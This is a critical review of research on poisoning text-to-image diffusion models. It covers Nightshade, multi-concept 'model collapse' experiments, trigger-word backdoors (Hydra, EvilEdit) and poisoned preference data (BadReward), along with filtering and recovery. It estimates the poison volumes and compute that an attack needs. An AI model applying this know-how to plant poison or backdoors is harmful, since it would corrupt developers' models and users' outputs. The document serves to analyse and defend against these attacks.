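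The ratio of poison to clean data needed for collapse may vary with scale. In the model trained from scratch, a single-concept attack needed poison equal to about 2 per cent of the clean data on related concepts. The pretrained models had been trained on an average of 986,000 such images for each of the 121 concepts in the main tests. Two per cent of that is about 20,000 poison samples per concept, or 10 million for 500 concepts. Attacks on randomly chosen nouns would often need fewer, since most nouns are rarer than those 121 concepts. Both totals extrapolate from a training run with one six-hundredth as much data.

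A large group could plausibly make this many poison images. Nightshade had 250,000 downloads in its first five days, and the researchers reported talks with companies that wanted to apply it to collections of several hundred million images. One poison image took an average of 94 seconds to make on a high-end consumer graphics card. At that speed, 30 million images would take about 780,000 GPU-hours, five times as many as training the first Stable Diffusion took, though on a different kind of processor. Split among 250,000 users, the work would come to 120 images and about three hours each. For the attack to succeed, a developer would still have to scrape the images and fail to filter them out, and the users would have to target the same few hundred words.

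## The same laboratory's follow-up experiments on collapse

The Nightshade experiment did not establish whether a collapsed model produces nothing recognisable or just the wrong pictures, or whether targeted words suffer more than untargeted ones. In 2024 Ding and colleagues ran a larger set of experiments that scored the two groups of words separately. Shan and Ding worked on both papers, so the new results reproduce the laboratory's own finding but do not independently confirm it. *Awakening the Hydra* (2026), a study of planting many backdoors in one model, already treats collapse as an established effect that such an attacker must avoid.

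### A training run of fixed size

The main experiments continue training Stable Diffusion 1.5 on a fixed total of 50,000 pairs. Poisoned samples replace clean ones, at 40 per concept, whereas the Nightshade experiment added them to the clean data. Targeting 100, 250 or 500 concepts gives a poison fraction of 8, 20 or 40 per cent and leaves 46,000, 40,000 or 30,000 clean pairs. As in the Nightshade experiment, the amount of poison rises with the number of concepts.

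The group chose targets at random from the 500 most common object nouns in LAION-Aesthetic captions, and the largest run used all 500. They also chose a destination concept at random for each target. For dirty-label poison, they generated pictures of the destination with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and paired them with real captions about the target. For clean-label poison, they used the released Nightshade code.

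Ding's group tested each model on 1,000 nouns, the 500 possible targets and 500 other common nouns, with five images per noun. An image counts as accurate if its CLIP alignment score exceeds 0.236. They chose that threshold because about 10 per cent of a clean model's images score below it, so the clean model's accuracy is 0.90. They also scored how attractive each image looks on a CLIP-based aesthetics scale, with a pass mark of 6.5. A model's "utility" is the share of its images that pass both tests.

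### Attention maps without an object

The researchers first looked at cross-attention maps. When they poisoned a single concept, they saw the same kind of swap as in the Nightshade tests. After they poisoned "bird" with 200 samples in a run of 20,000, the map for "bird" outlined a chandelier. When they poisoned "fish" instead, the map for "bird" still outlined a bird.

Poisoning hundreds of words gave a different result. Ding and colleagues tracked two untargeted words, "seashell" and "balloon", whose text-embedding distance from every target was more than 4.8. As the number of targets rose from 100 to 500, the outlines in both maps gave way to what the paper calls "scattered random noise", and the images became incoherent. With 500 targets, the same happened to "turtle", which was untargeted, and to "apple", which the poison was meant to turn into a hat. For prompts with two objects, such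 as a dog wearing a hat, the maps for the two words became nearly identical, so the model no longer linked each word to its own part of the picture.

These maps differ from those of a swapped word, which clearly show the destination concept. They are less useful for identifying the cause, because a map records where the features of a generated picture match a word. If the picture contains no object, there is nothing to outline, whichever part of the model failed.

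### Targeted words fare no worse than others

The accuracy scores for Stable Diffusion 1.5 are:

| Targeted concepts | Dirty-label: untargeted words | Dirty-label: targeted words | Clean-label: untargeted words | Clean-label: targeted words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | – | 0.90 | – |
| 100 | 0.656 | 0.638 | 0.717 | 0.81 |
| 250 | 0.435 | 0.427 | 0.625 | 0.604 |
| 500 | 0.34 | 0.374 | 0.548 | 0.584 |

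Both kinds of poison lower accuracy on words that nobody targeted, and dirty-label poison lowers it more. There is no tipping point in this range, although the word "implosion" suggests one. With dirty-label poison, the first 100 poisoned concepts lowered accuracy on untargeted words by 24 points, the next 150 by 22 and the last 250 by fewer than 10.

More surprisingly, targeted words do about as well as untargeted ones. In the Nightshade tests on single concepts, the targeted word was always the worst affected. Here, 40 samples per word are apparently too few to teach the false associations reliably, although enough such samples together damage the whole vocabulary. The weak effect on targeted words is unsurprising for dirty-label poison, since the earlier attack on pretrained models needed 750 samples to reach an 85 per cent success rate, but it is harder to explain for clean-label poison,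 because Nightshade reported success rates of 70 to 80 per cent with only 50 samples.

The strangest result is the score of 0.81 for 100 clean-label targets, which is 9 points above the score for untargeted words. It is not a misprint, because weighting the two scores by the 100 targeted and 900 untargeted words in the test gives 0.726, exactly the average the paper reports for all words. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, although the 0.81 comes from only 500 images and the five images for each word probably tend to succeed or fail together.

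Two explanations seem plausible, and the paper discusses neither. The targets are all very common nouns, while more than half of the untargeted words are less common, so the targets may have been easier to draw from the start. Dirty-label poison could then have cancelled this advantage while the weaker clean-label poison did not. Alternatively, the clean-label poison may have helped the model draw the targets. If the alteration moves an image's latent only part of the way to the destination concept, the model may still learn something correct about the target from a clean-label sample. Each word's accuracy before poisoning would distinguish the two explanations.

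### Do the altered images do harm of their own?

Given the 0.81, clean-label images may damage a model simply because they are altered, regardless of what it learns from their captions. In one run, untargeted words lost 18 points while targeted words lost only 9, so something other than successful swaps was doing harm.

Dirty-label poison uses unaltered images, yet it lowers accuracy more than clean-label poison does at every level, so the alterations can't be necessary for the damage. But they do seem to affect how the output looks. With 250 targets, 81.7 per cent of images pass the aesthetics test after dirty-label poisoning and 78.2 per cent after clean-label poisoning. With 500, the figures are 76.6 and 72.1 per cent. The clean-label models thus match their prompts more often but produce attractive images less often, as we would expect if the alterations were causing damage. The comparison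 is imperfect because the dirty-label images came from Stable Diffusion 1.5 itself and may have been unusually easy for it to learn from. A cleaner test, which the paper doesn't include, would pair the altered images with captions that name the destination concept.

The same scores help with the question of wrong pictures versus unusable ones. The paper gives the share of images that pass each test and the share that pass both, and the rest follows by subtraction:

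| Model | Passes both tests | Attractive, but does not match the prompt | Matches, but unattractive | Fails both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 88% | 2% | 2% | 8% |
| 100 targets, dirty-label | 58% | 27% | 8% | 7% |
| 250 targets, dirty-label | 42% | 40% | 2% | 17% |
| 500 targets, dirty-label | 36% | 41% | 0% | 23% |
| 100 targets, clean-label | 66% | 19% | 6% | 9% |
| 250 targets, clean-label | 55% | 23% | 7% | 15% |
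| 500 targets, clean-label | 47% | 25% | 9% | 19% |

Even in the worst case, only 23 per cent of images fail both tests, and a larger group look good but do not match the prompt. The abstract's description of a model that "outputs random, incoherent images at large" fits the published examples better than these averages. It would be more accurate to say that the model produces wrong pictures for most prompts and ruined pictures for some.

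That reading holds only if images with no content fail the aesthetics test. The empty images in the paper's appendix do appear to fail it. But Ding and colleagues checked attention maps by hand and found that most showed scattered noise. If that is also true of the model with 500 dirty-label targets, where 77 per cent of images pass the test, at least a quarter of its images pass despite a scattered map. Ratings from people who had not seen the maps would show what is in those images.

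### Other versions of Stable Diffusion

The group repeated the dirty-label experiment on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and Stable Diffusion XL, and on models that they trained from scratch with 150,000 pairs. Each cell gives accuracy on untargeted words, then utility:

| Targeted concepts | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Stable Diffusion XL | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 / 0.884 | 0.912 / 0.891 | 0.882 / 0.877 | 0.762 / 0.728 |
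| 100 | 0.656 / 0.576 | 0.854 / 0.181 | 0.565 / 0.495 | 0.643 / 0.522 |
| 250 | 0.435 / 0.416 | 0.827 / 0.170 | 0.520 / 0.456 | 0.537 / 0.468 |
| 500 | 0.34 / 0.356 | 0.740 / 0.116 | 0.474 / 0.384 | 0.516 / 0.478 |

(Utility covers all 1,000 words, which is why it can exceed the accuracy on untargeted words in the last row.)

Every model gets worse, which is good evidence that the effect isn't limited to one version, but the details vary a lot. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, the share of attractive images falls from 95 to 29 per cent with the first 100 targets and then hardly changes. Many of the images are a single block of colour. Yet 85 per cent of the images still count as accurate, so either many images with no visible object pass the accuracy test or much of the output is recognisable but ugly. The test's pass mark of 0.236 came from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and may be too lenient for 2.1.

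Ding and colleagues suspect the autoencoder (the image encoder and decoder). Stable Diffusion 2.1 uses the same encoder as version 1.5, but its developers trained the decoder further on high-quality images, and they retrained the whole autoencoder for Stable Diffusion XL. On this account, a damaged denoiser produces unusual latents, and an autoencoder fitted too closely to good images cannot decode them sensibly. The shared encoder makes this easy to check for version 2.1, because the older decoder should be able to decode the newer model's latents. If it produced blurry objects instead of colour blocks, the newer decoder would be at fault.

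The paper also describes Stable Diffusion XL as more vulnerable than version 1.5, but that holds only with 100 targets. With 250 and 500 targets, XL's utility is slightly higher than version 1.5's.

The models trained from scratch stop deteriorating after 250 targets, and their utility rises by a point. Their poison fraction is uncertain. The text gives 40 samples per concept, so the samples for 500 concepts would make up 13 per cent of the 150,000 pairs. But it also states that the fraction matches the earlier runs, which would require 120 samples per concept, or 40 per cent of the pairs.

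### Amount of poison or number of words?

None of these experiments varied the number of poisoned concepts while keeping the total amount of poison fixed, but three other sets of runs provide indirect evidence about the effect of doing so.

In the first set of experiments, described in an appendix, Ding and colleagues poisoned one concept in each of five versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5, using a poison fraction of 1 per cent. Accuracy on the targeted word fell to 0.116, meaning the models usually drew the wrong thing, but 92 per cent of its images still looked attractive. Accuracy on 500 untargeted words was 0.832 ± 0.018.

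The paper calls this influence on other words minimal, but the score is 7 points below the clean model's. Spreading 8 per cent dirty-label poison over 100 words lowered the score by 24 points. Per unit of poison, concentrating it on one word did more harm to the rest of the vocabulary than spreading it out. This may only mean that the first small dose of any poison does the most damage. The 7-point drop could also come from the training settings, because the paper specifies a learning rate for the poisoned models without making clear whether the clean one used it. If so, 0.83 is a fairer baseline than 0.90, and the loss from 100 targets shrinks to 18 points for dirty-label poison and 11 or 12 for clean-label.

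The second set of experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. Ding and colleagues trained models from scratch and gave each targeted class 3,000 mislabelled images alongside its 5,000 correct ones. Two targeted classes make the poison fraction 11 per cent, and eight make it 32 per cent. Accuracy on untargeted classes dropped from 0.964 to 0.620 with two targets but was higher with four (0.679) and six (0.680). The group concludes that these models did not collapse. The paper gives 0.874 for eight targets, but this doesn't fit the average it reports for all ten classes, so one of the numbers in that row must be wrong. The other rows suggest that a high poison fraction is not enough to cause collapse when there are few concepts to confuse, though a model with ten possible prompts is a very simple case.

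An experiment on ImageNet, which has 1,000 object classes, gives more support to the idea that the number of targets matters. The researchers trained a clean model on 1.2 million images and then updated it on 5,000 pairs, 50 from each of 100 classes. In a targeted class, all 50 pairs were false.

| Targeted classes | Poison fraction | Accuracy, untargeted classes | Accuracy, targeted classes |
|---|---|---|---|
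| 0 | 0% | 0.735 | – |
| 10 | 10% | 0.724 | 0.013 |
| 50 | 50% | 0.567 | 0.002 |
| 100 | 100% | 0.190 | 0.000 |

With ten targets, the attack destroyed the model's accuracy on the targeted classes but lowered its accuracy on the others by barely a point. Stable Diffusion 1.5 lost 24 points of accuracy when a similar fraction of poison was spread over 100 words. A difference like this is expected if the number of targets causes collapse, but the models, the accuracy tests and the length of the updates also differed.

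The ImageNet collapse is poor evidence about realistic attacks. Ding's group reports that it begins when more than 50 classes are poisoned, at which point most of the training data is false. At 100 classes, every pair in the update is false, so the model could hardly be expected to keep working.

### Filtering and recovery

The group considered defences only against clean-label poison. Discarding the pairs whose captions fit their images worst would remove half of the poison but also 21 per cent of the clean data. In the run with 500 targets, that would lower the poison fraction from 40 to only about 30 per cent. Filtering out samples that are unusually hard to learn looked no better, because poison and clean data scored similarly on the researchers' substitute for training loss. Both conclusions come from comparing score distributions, not from training a model on filtered data.

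They did test recovery. Starting from the model with 500 clean-label targets, they continued training on clean data:

| Additional clean pairs | Untargeted words | Targeted words |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.548 | 0.584 |
| 5,000 | 0.652 | 0.668 |
| 10,000 | 0.692 | 0.712 |
| 20,000 | 0.734 | 0.696 |
| 30,000 | 0.718 | 0.748 |

On average, training on 30,000 pairs recovers half of the lost accuracy, and more than half of that gain comes from the first 5,000. Progress then slows, so Ding and colleagues recommend reverting to a copy of the model saved before the attack. This is sensible if the developer has such a copy and knows when the poison arrived. It is unknown whether much longer training would recover the rest.

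Targeted and untargeted words recover at about the same rate. The Nightshade attack on a single concept still succeeded 84 per cent of the time after the model trained on 200,000 further clean pairs, but the targeted words in the collapsed model show no sign of such a lasting association with their destinations.

### Is collapse just accumulated bleed-through?

The earlier estimate from the Nightshade averages suggested that 250 random targets would leave only about one word in ten with no target within a distance of 6. More generally, in a vocabulary of 2,000 concepts, the chance that a word has none of n random targets among its k neighbours is about

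(1 − k/2,000)ⁿ

which gives the following shares of words with no target nearby:

| Random targets | None within 3 (k = 5) | None within 6 (k = 18) | None within 9 (k = 70) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 78% | 40% | 3% |
| 250 | 53% | 10% | under 0.1% |
| 500 | 29% | 1% | practically none |

The formula assumes that targets are independent and words are evenly spread, and clustering leaves more words without a nearby target. If half of all words had 34 neighbours within a distance of 6 and half had 2, the average would still be 18, but 40 per cent of words would have none of the 250 targets within that distance, instead of 10 per cent. The targets and test words in the 2024 experiments were also common nouns rather than a random sample, so they could have more or fewer neighbours than average.

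Even so, the table shows that a distance above 4.8 is little reason to call "seashell" and "balloon" unrelated to the targets. By the same averages, a word would have 13 of 500 targets at distances between 6 and 9, where a single Nightshade attack with 100 samples made 22 per cent of images fail. It also means little that 78.4 per cent of the 500 nouns outside the target list have no synonym on it, since poisoning "dog" damaged "husky", which isn't a synonym.

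The amount of damage is well within what bleed-through could cause. If attacks act independently, the accuracy of untargeted words should be about

0.90 · e^(−qn/2,000)

where q is the number of concepts, out of 2,000, that one attack ruins. Fitting this to the dirty-label results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 gives q of about 6 for 100 and 250 targets and 4 for 500. The equivalent for Nightshade attacks with 100 samples was 21, so the fitted values are modest.

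Its distribution fits much less well. Bleed-through should be worst at the centre, and here the targeted words are no worse off than the others. Changing the targets made little difference either. When the group poisoned the nouns ranked 1,501 to 2,000 by frequency instead of the top 500, utility on a fixed set of untargeted words was 0.392 instead of 0.375. Both target lists may cover the vocabulary equally well, but the result is also what one would expect if the damage hardly depends on which words an attacker picks. (The 0.375 is itself higher than the accuracy of 0.34 in the main results for untargeted words, which is impossible for the same images, so the word lists or runs must differ and gaps of a few points mean little.)

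A third possibility is that attacks too distant to damage a word on their own do so together. The linear picture of cross-attention illustrates this, again with invented numbers. Suppose that each attack shifts the output for its own target by one unit in a random direction, and that every other word has a cosine of 0.2 with that target, as "teapot" had with "dog" in the earlier example. One attack moves an untargeted word by 0.2 units, perhaps too little to notice. Random shifts add up as the square root of their number, so 100 attacks move it by about

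0.2 · √100 = 2 units

and 500 attacks by 4.5. A targeted word receives its own unit as well, but because the directions are random, its total with 100 attacks is only about 2.2. The two groups therefore suffer almost equally, and the combined shift points towards no particular destination, which might produce an image with no clear object.

This would explain how a word can survive any single attack but fail under hundreds. However, this explanation does not account for the clean data in the same training run, which move every word back towards its proper meaning, and nobody has measured the shifts in a collapsed model. Ding and colleagues prefer a different explanation, that a model collapses when poison makes the links between words and images in its training data too hard to learn.

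## What other research groups have found about collapse

No research group outside Chicago appears to have repeated the many-concept experiment. Two searches of the preprint archive arXiv, one for re-runs and one for tests of Nightshade on the newer models FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3, found no repetition. The closest outside work is *Awakening the Hydra*, in which researchers at four Chinese universities put up to 500 false associations into one model. Other groups have poisoned one concept at a time, studied a different kind of collapse, or cited the Chicago results without testing them.

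### Five hundred backdoors in one model

A rare word in the prompt triggers each of these backdoors. For example, "a photo of sunglass" should still produce sunglasses, but with the trigger added it should produce a sandwich. People often download an image generator, train it further and share the result, so one model could collect backdoors from several sources. The researchers behind Hydra, a method for preventing collapse, treat collapse as an instability that arises when these backdoor associations interfere with one another.

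They simulated eight attackers who retrained Stable Diffusion 1.5 one after another, with a total of 50, 150, 250 or 500 concept pairs divided among them. They ran the same test with five published attacks, including Nightshade. The table gives the results for 500 pairs on LAION data. "Attack success" is the share of triggered prompts that produced the destination concept. "Clean accuracy" is the share of ordinary prompts that produced the right picture.

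| Method | Attack success (CLIP) | Clean accuracy (human) | Clean accuracy (CLIP) | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model | – | 100% | 95.9% | 18.7 |
| EvilEdit | 19.3% | 22.4% | 18.6% | 80.9 |
| Villan | 1.1% | 29.7% | 28.9% | 23.2 |
| Bagm | 60.3% | 58.3% | 55.8% | 21.6 |
| Nightshade | 90.8% | 59.1% | 56.7% | 21.6 |
| Rickroll | 62.2% | 80.8% | 79.2% | 22.5 |
| Hydra | 95.1% | 96.6% | 93.4% | 20.1 |

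EvilEdit comes closest to general collapse. Its FID rose from 40.1 with 50 pairs to 80.9 with 500, and most ordinary prompts produced the wrong picture. The success rate of its backdoors also fell, from 75 to 19 per cent. Villan's clean accuracy was just as poor with 50 pairs as with 500, and its backdoors almost never worked, so the number of pairs can't explain its failure.

The Nightshade baseline deteriorated differently. Between 50 and 500 pairs, its clean accuracy, as measured by CLIP, fell from 81 to 57 per cent. But its FID stayed between 20 and 22, slightly above the clean model's 18.7, whereas in the original Chicago experiment FID for Stable Diffusion XL rose from 15.0 to 47.4. Its attractiveness score fell only from 5.1 to 4.7. The baseline probably drew many wrong pictures that still looked like normal images. This agrees with the aesthetics scores of Ding and colleagues, in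 which wrong but attractive pictures outnumbered ruined ones, and does not fit the idea that a model with 500 poisoned concepts produces mostly noise.

EvilEdit's FID of 80.9 is another reason to doubt the Chicago noise baseline. The model still produces correct images for about a fifth of ordinary prompts, yet its score is far worse than the 49.4 that Shan and colleagues report for pure noise. The two groups used different reference images, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large difference.

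### Was the Nightshade baseline really Nightshade?

The original Nightshade attack has no trigger, but *Awakening the Hydra* gave every method the same concept pairs with corresponding triggers, apparently turning Nightshade into a backdoor attack. The scores support this, because attack success and clean accuracy add up to 147 per cent with 500 pairs. That would be impossible if both were measured on the same prompts, since a picture of a sandwich can't also count as a correct picture of sunglasses.

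It is also unclear which words the clean accuracy covers. The researchers average it across attackers, as they do attack success, and their example of an ordinary prompt names a targeted concept without its trigger. If all the ordinary prompts were like this, the fall to 57 per cent shows that backdoors affect targeted words even when the trigger is absent, but it doesn't show the damage to untargeted words that the claim of general collapse requires. Scores for untargeted words, grouped by their distance from the nearest target, would have shown whether the damage reached them.

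The paper does not give the number of poison samples per concept or the poison fraction. The attackers retrained the model in sequence, while the Chicago group put all its poison into a single training run. Ding and colleagues measured 55 per cent accuracy on untargeted words after poisoning 500 concepts with clean-label samples. This is close to the 57 per cent here, but the experiments differ in so many ways that the match could easily be a coincidence.

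The scores themselves need some caution:

- CLIP counted an image as correct if its similarity to the prompt exceeded the 25th percentile for clean images. By that definition, a clean model should pass about 75 per cent of the time, but the paper gives 95.9.
- EvilEdit's scores are identical for LAION, MSCOCO and ImageNet, although the clean model's scores differ between the three. The researchers may have measured EvilEdit once and repeated the figures.
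- Nightshade's scores on MSCOCO with 50 pairs are 76.1 and 75.8 per cent for attack success and 74.0 and 41.7 for clean accuracy. The same four numbers appear in another table, for ordinary training with random triggers on LAION. Either someone copied a row by mistake, or the "Nightshade" baseline was little more than ordinary training on mismatched pairs.

The human ratings avoid the problem with the CLIP threshold, but they come from 100 images per model, with one judge per image. At that sample size, a score near 59 per cent has a margin of error of about 10 points, though the researchers averaged their results over several runs.

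### What preventing collapse suggests about its cause

With 500 pairs, Hydra kept clean accuracy above 93 per cent and raised FID by only 1.4 points, so 500 false associations are not enough on their own to make a model collapse.

In a smaller experiment that supports this, the researchers removed one or both of Hydra's two main components while keeping 50 pairs. Clean accuracy, measured with CLIP, was 94 per cent for the full method and 82, 42 and 25 per cent for the reduced versions. The number of pairs was the same each time, so the difference came from how the model learned them. On ImageNet, Hydra's clean accuracy rose with the number of pairs, from 62 per cent with 50 pairs to 90 per cent with 500. The researchers don't explain this rise, which is the opposite of what steadily accumulating damage would cause.

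EvilEdit uses no training images. It directly rewrites the matrices in cross-attention, as Orgad and colleagues did to turn dogs green, and hundreds of these edits were enough to damage the model's output on ordinary prompts. That damage can't be due to altered images, a high poison fraction or too much training on poor data, which could each explain the Chicago results. It fits the earlier calculation, in which many small shifts, each harmless alone, add up to a large one. But EvilEdit also has no clean data to help restore the other words' proper meanings, so the damage is probably worse than it would be in a normal training run.

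Hydra's success is limited evidence about ordinary poisoning, because a backdoor leaves the normal meaning of "dog" in place and attaches the false one to a different phrase. With Nightshade, the model learns two incompatible meanings for the same word, one from the poison and one from the clean captions. If such conflicts cause collapse, hundreds of well-separated backdoors should do much less harm than hundreds of poisoned words. That would agree with Ding and colleagues' proposal that collapse occurs when the associations in the training data become too hard to learn.

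The Hydra experiments don't directly test whether conflict over the meaning of ordinary words causes collapse, because the method changes several parts of training at once, including a part of the model that the Chicago group kept frozen. A better test would train two models on the same 500 pairs with the same number of samples, adding a trigger word to every false caption for one model but not the other. If only the model trained without the trigger word collapsed, that conflict would be the likely cause.

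### Where the citations lead

*Awakening the Hydra* cites three works for the finding that image generators collapse when they learn too many concepts. Only one of them, a 2024 paper by Ding and four colleagues at the University of Chicago, concerns poisoning.

The second, *Graph Optimal Transport for Cross-Domain Alignment* (Chen, Gan and colleagues, 2020), appeared three years before Nightshade and is about matching items in one kind of data, such as words, to items in another, such as parts of an image. The third, by Shumailov and colleagues (*Nature*, 2024), describes how models get worse when they train on the output of earlier models. So none of the three citations provides independent evidence of collapse from poisoning.

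The effect in the *Nature* paper is usually called "model collapse", which is easy to confuse with the Chicago group's "model implosion". It occurs in image generators too. In *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning*, researchers repeatedly trained a text-to-image model on its own pictures, and image quality deteriorated severely in every case, without anyone introducing a false association. The main factor was the guidance scale, which controls how strongly the model follows the prompt. *Model Collapse* (2026), an essay on images made with such models, notes that people have so far seen this kind of collapse mainly in experiments.

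Training a model on its own output, regardless of the captions, may still account for some of the damage in the Chicago results. In their main dirty-label runs, Ding and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on its own pictures, which made up 40 per cent of the data when there were 500 targets. This effect can't explain all of the damage, because the clean-label poison, which consisted of altered versions of existing pictures, also lowered accuracy, and because the Chicago runs involved only one round of such training. A control run with the same generated pictures and correct captions would show how much this effect contributes.

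Other papers repeat the Chicago findings as background. For instance, *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) describes "spillover" from "dog" to "wolf" and "puppy", citing the Nightshade paper. Such citations show that researchers find the result credible, but they add no measurements.

### Attacks on one concept at a time

Outside groups have tested single-concept attacks more often, and their results show no sign of general collapse. Chen and Zhu trained a model on 100 mislabelled pet pictures, in an attack modelled on Nightshade, and measured how well the model's images matched their prompts. The match got worse for prompts about cats and hardly changed for unrelated prompts. "Cat" was probably the destination concept, so the result mainly concerns damage to the concept whose pictures the attacker used.

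Chen and Zhu also studied backdoors in the text encoder. A backdoor for black-and-white photography reduced the CLIP alignment score by up to 0.10 for related prompts, but one for dogs caused no detectable difference between related and unrelated prompts. If styles also spread damage more widely when an attacker poisons the denoiser, 250 poisoned styles might harm a model more than 250 poisoned objects. The Chicago collapse experiments targeted only nouns.

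In *The Alignment Illusion*, Duan, Yao and colleagues attacked a later stage of training. Many developers now finish training an image generator by showing people pairs of pictures, asking which they prefer, and adjusting the model to produce more pictures like the ones they chose. Duan and colleagues poisoned 2 per cent of such preference data with their own attack, BadReward. They tried six associations, such as making every "CEO" bald or every "fruit" a strawberry.

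A test for wider damage used 1,920 general prompts. On both Stable Diffusion XL and Stable Diffusion 3.5, the alignment score and a score for human appeal changed by no more than 0.6 per cent. FID improved by 4.5 and 2.1 per cent respectively, probably because the reference images and many of the training images came from FLUX. On prompts containing a targeted phrase, FID worsened by 21 and 18 per cent.

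These results don't contradict the Chicago claim. Duan and colleagues appear to have trained a separate model for each association, and even six in one model would be far fewer than the hundred or more in the collapse experiments. Their associations were also milder. A model can learn to draw CEOs as bald while keeping the normal meaning of "CEO", but it has to give up the normal meaning of "dog" if the word comes to mean a cat.

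The comparison with Nightshade is more relevant. The table gives the share of images in which at least two of three vision-language models detected the added feature.

| Phrase → added feature | Stable Diffusion XL: clean | Stable Diffusion XL: Nightshade | Stable Diffusion 3.5: clean | Stable Diffusion 3.5: Nightshade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "traffic accident" → blood | 3% | 44% | 5% | 84% |
| "attractive lady" → black skin | 2% | 45% | 2% | 92% |
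| "CEO" → bald | 5% | 75% | 9% | 67% |
| "fruit" → strawberry | 9% | 91% | 6% | 94% |
| "cat" → anime style | 4% | 50% | 0% | 52% |
| "old" → eyeglasses | 27% | 89% | 8% | 63% |

The attack worked for all six associations on both models, averaging 66 per cent on Stable Diffusion XL and 75 per cent on Stable Diffusion 3.5. This is useful evidence from outside Chicago that poisoning a single concept works, and it doesn't depend on CLIP to evaluate the results. However, it may not be evidence about the hidden image alterations. Duan and colleagues write that the images in their direct poisoning of ordinary training data openly contain the added feature. If the same was true of their Nightshade baseline, it was a simpler attack than the one the released tool performs.

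The researchers measured general quality only for BadReward, not for the models they had poisoned with Nightshade. Running the same 1,920 prompts through those models would have independently tested whether a single Nightshade attack leaves images for unrelated prompts intact.

### Newer models

Stable Diffusion 3.5 differs from the models in the Chicago experiments in its denoiser and text encoders. According to *Tuning Just Enough* (2026), Stable Diffusion XL combines two versions of CLIP, while FLUX uses two encoders, Stable Diffusion 3 uses three and HiDream-I1 uses four. The last three models' encoders include large language models such as T5-XXL or Llama 3.1. The paper describes the security of such designs as "largely unexplored".

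Duan's group found in tests that adding encoders does not prevent a targeted attack. It is unknown whether adding them changes how damage spreads to other words. The Nightshade paper's cut-off of 4.8 and its distance bands would need new values, since a word's nearest neighbours may differ between encoders. With several encoders, it isn't obvious which distance to use. Erasure experiments on FLUX by Wang and colleagues suggest that switching to T5 would not confine the damage to the targeted word.

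The Hydra researchers also tried their own method on Stable Diffusion XL and Stable Diffusion 3.5, where clean accuracy stayed between 90 and 96 per cent. The Stable Diffusion 1.5 scores in that comparison match those for 50 pairs, so the other two models probably had 50 pairs too. The comparison includes neither FID nor any of the five other attacks, so it doesn't show whether hundreds of poisoned words would collapse a newer model.

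Changes in how developers train models could matter as much as the encoders. Duan and colleagues surveyed 14 image generators and found that all five with public technical reports since August 2025 used preference training. They also showed that this stage can weaken earlier poison. They taught Stable Diffusion 3.5 to draw Donald Trump for prompts about a "joker", then trained it on clean preferences, and the false association gradually faded. But the clean training concentrated on the poisoned word by using a wide range of joker prompts. A developer couldn't do this without knowing which hundreds of words are poisoned, and nobody has tested whether general preference training would repair a collapsed model.

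### Products in use and informal tests

Nightshade has been publicly available since January 2024 (University of Chicago, *Download Nightshade*, 2024). Developers who have scraped the web since then may have collected poisoned images, but none of the studies discussed here documents a deployed model that collapsed as a result. The two arXiv searches did not cover news reports, user forums or model-sharing sites, so they could have missed reports of such a collapse or a published poisoned model.

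Even a thorough search might not settle the matter. A company whose update collapsed would probably go back to the previous version without releasing the damaged one. If a released model did get worse, outsiders would rarely have the training data they need to tell poisoning from other causes. We would also expect to see no public failure if poisoned images are too rare or if filters remove enough of them.

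A research group could use the public code for making poison samples to repeat the Chicago experiment. The code lets researchers choose the destination concept, which the app selects automatically. According to the accompanying notes, *nightshade release*, the code also limits changes to an image differently from the app, which gives more stable results but more visible changes. A repetition using this code would therefore test a slightly different attack from the one artists use.

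The same notes advise against testing Nightshade with DreamBooth or LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on instead of the whole model, because both are designed for small-scale training. These are among the cheapest ways for a hobbyist to try the tool at home. If someone trains a LoRA on a few dozen treated pictures and sees no damage, the result applies to that kind of training but not to a full update with thousands of poison samples. Severe damage would be equally hard to interpret, because training on a few similar pictures can distort a model even without poison. Such informal tests also usually involve one subject or artist, so they can't show what happens when hundreds of concepts are poisoned together.
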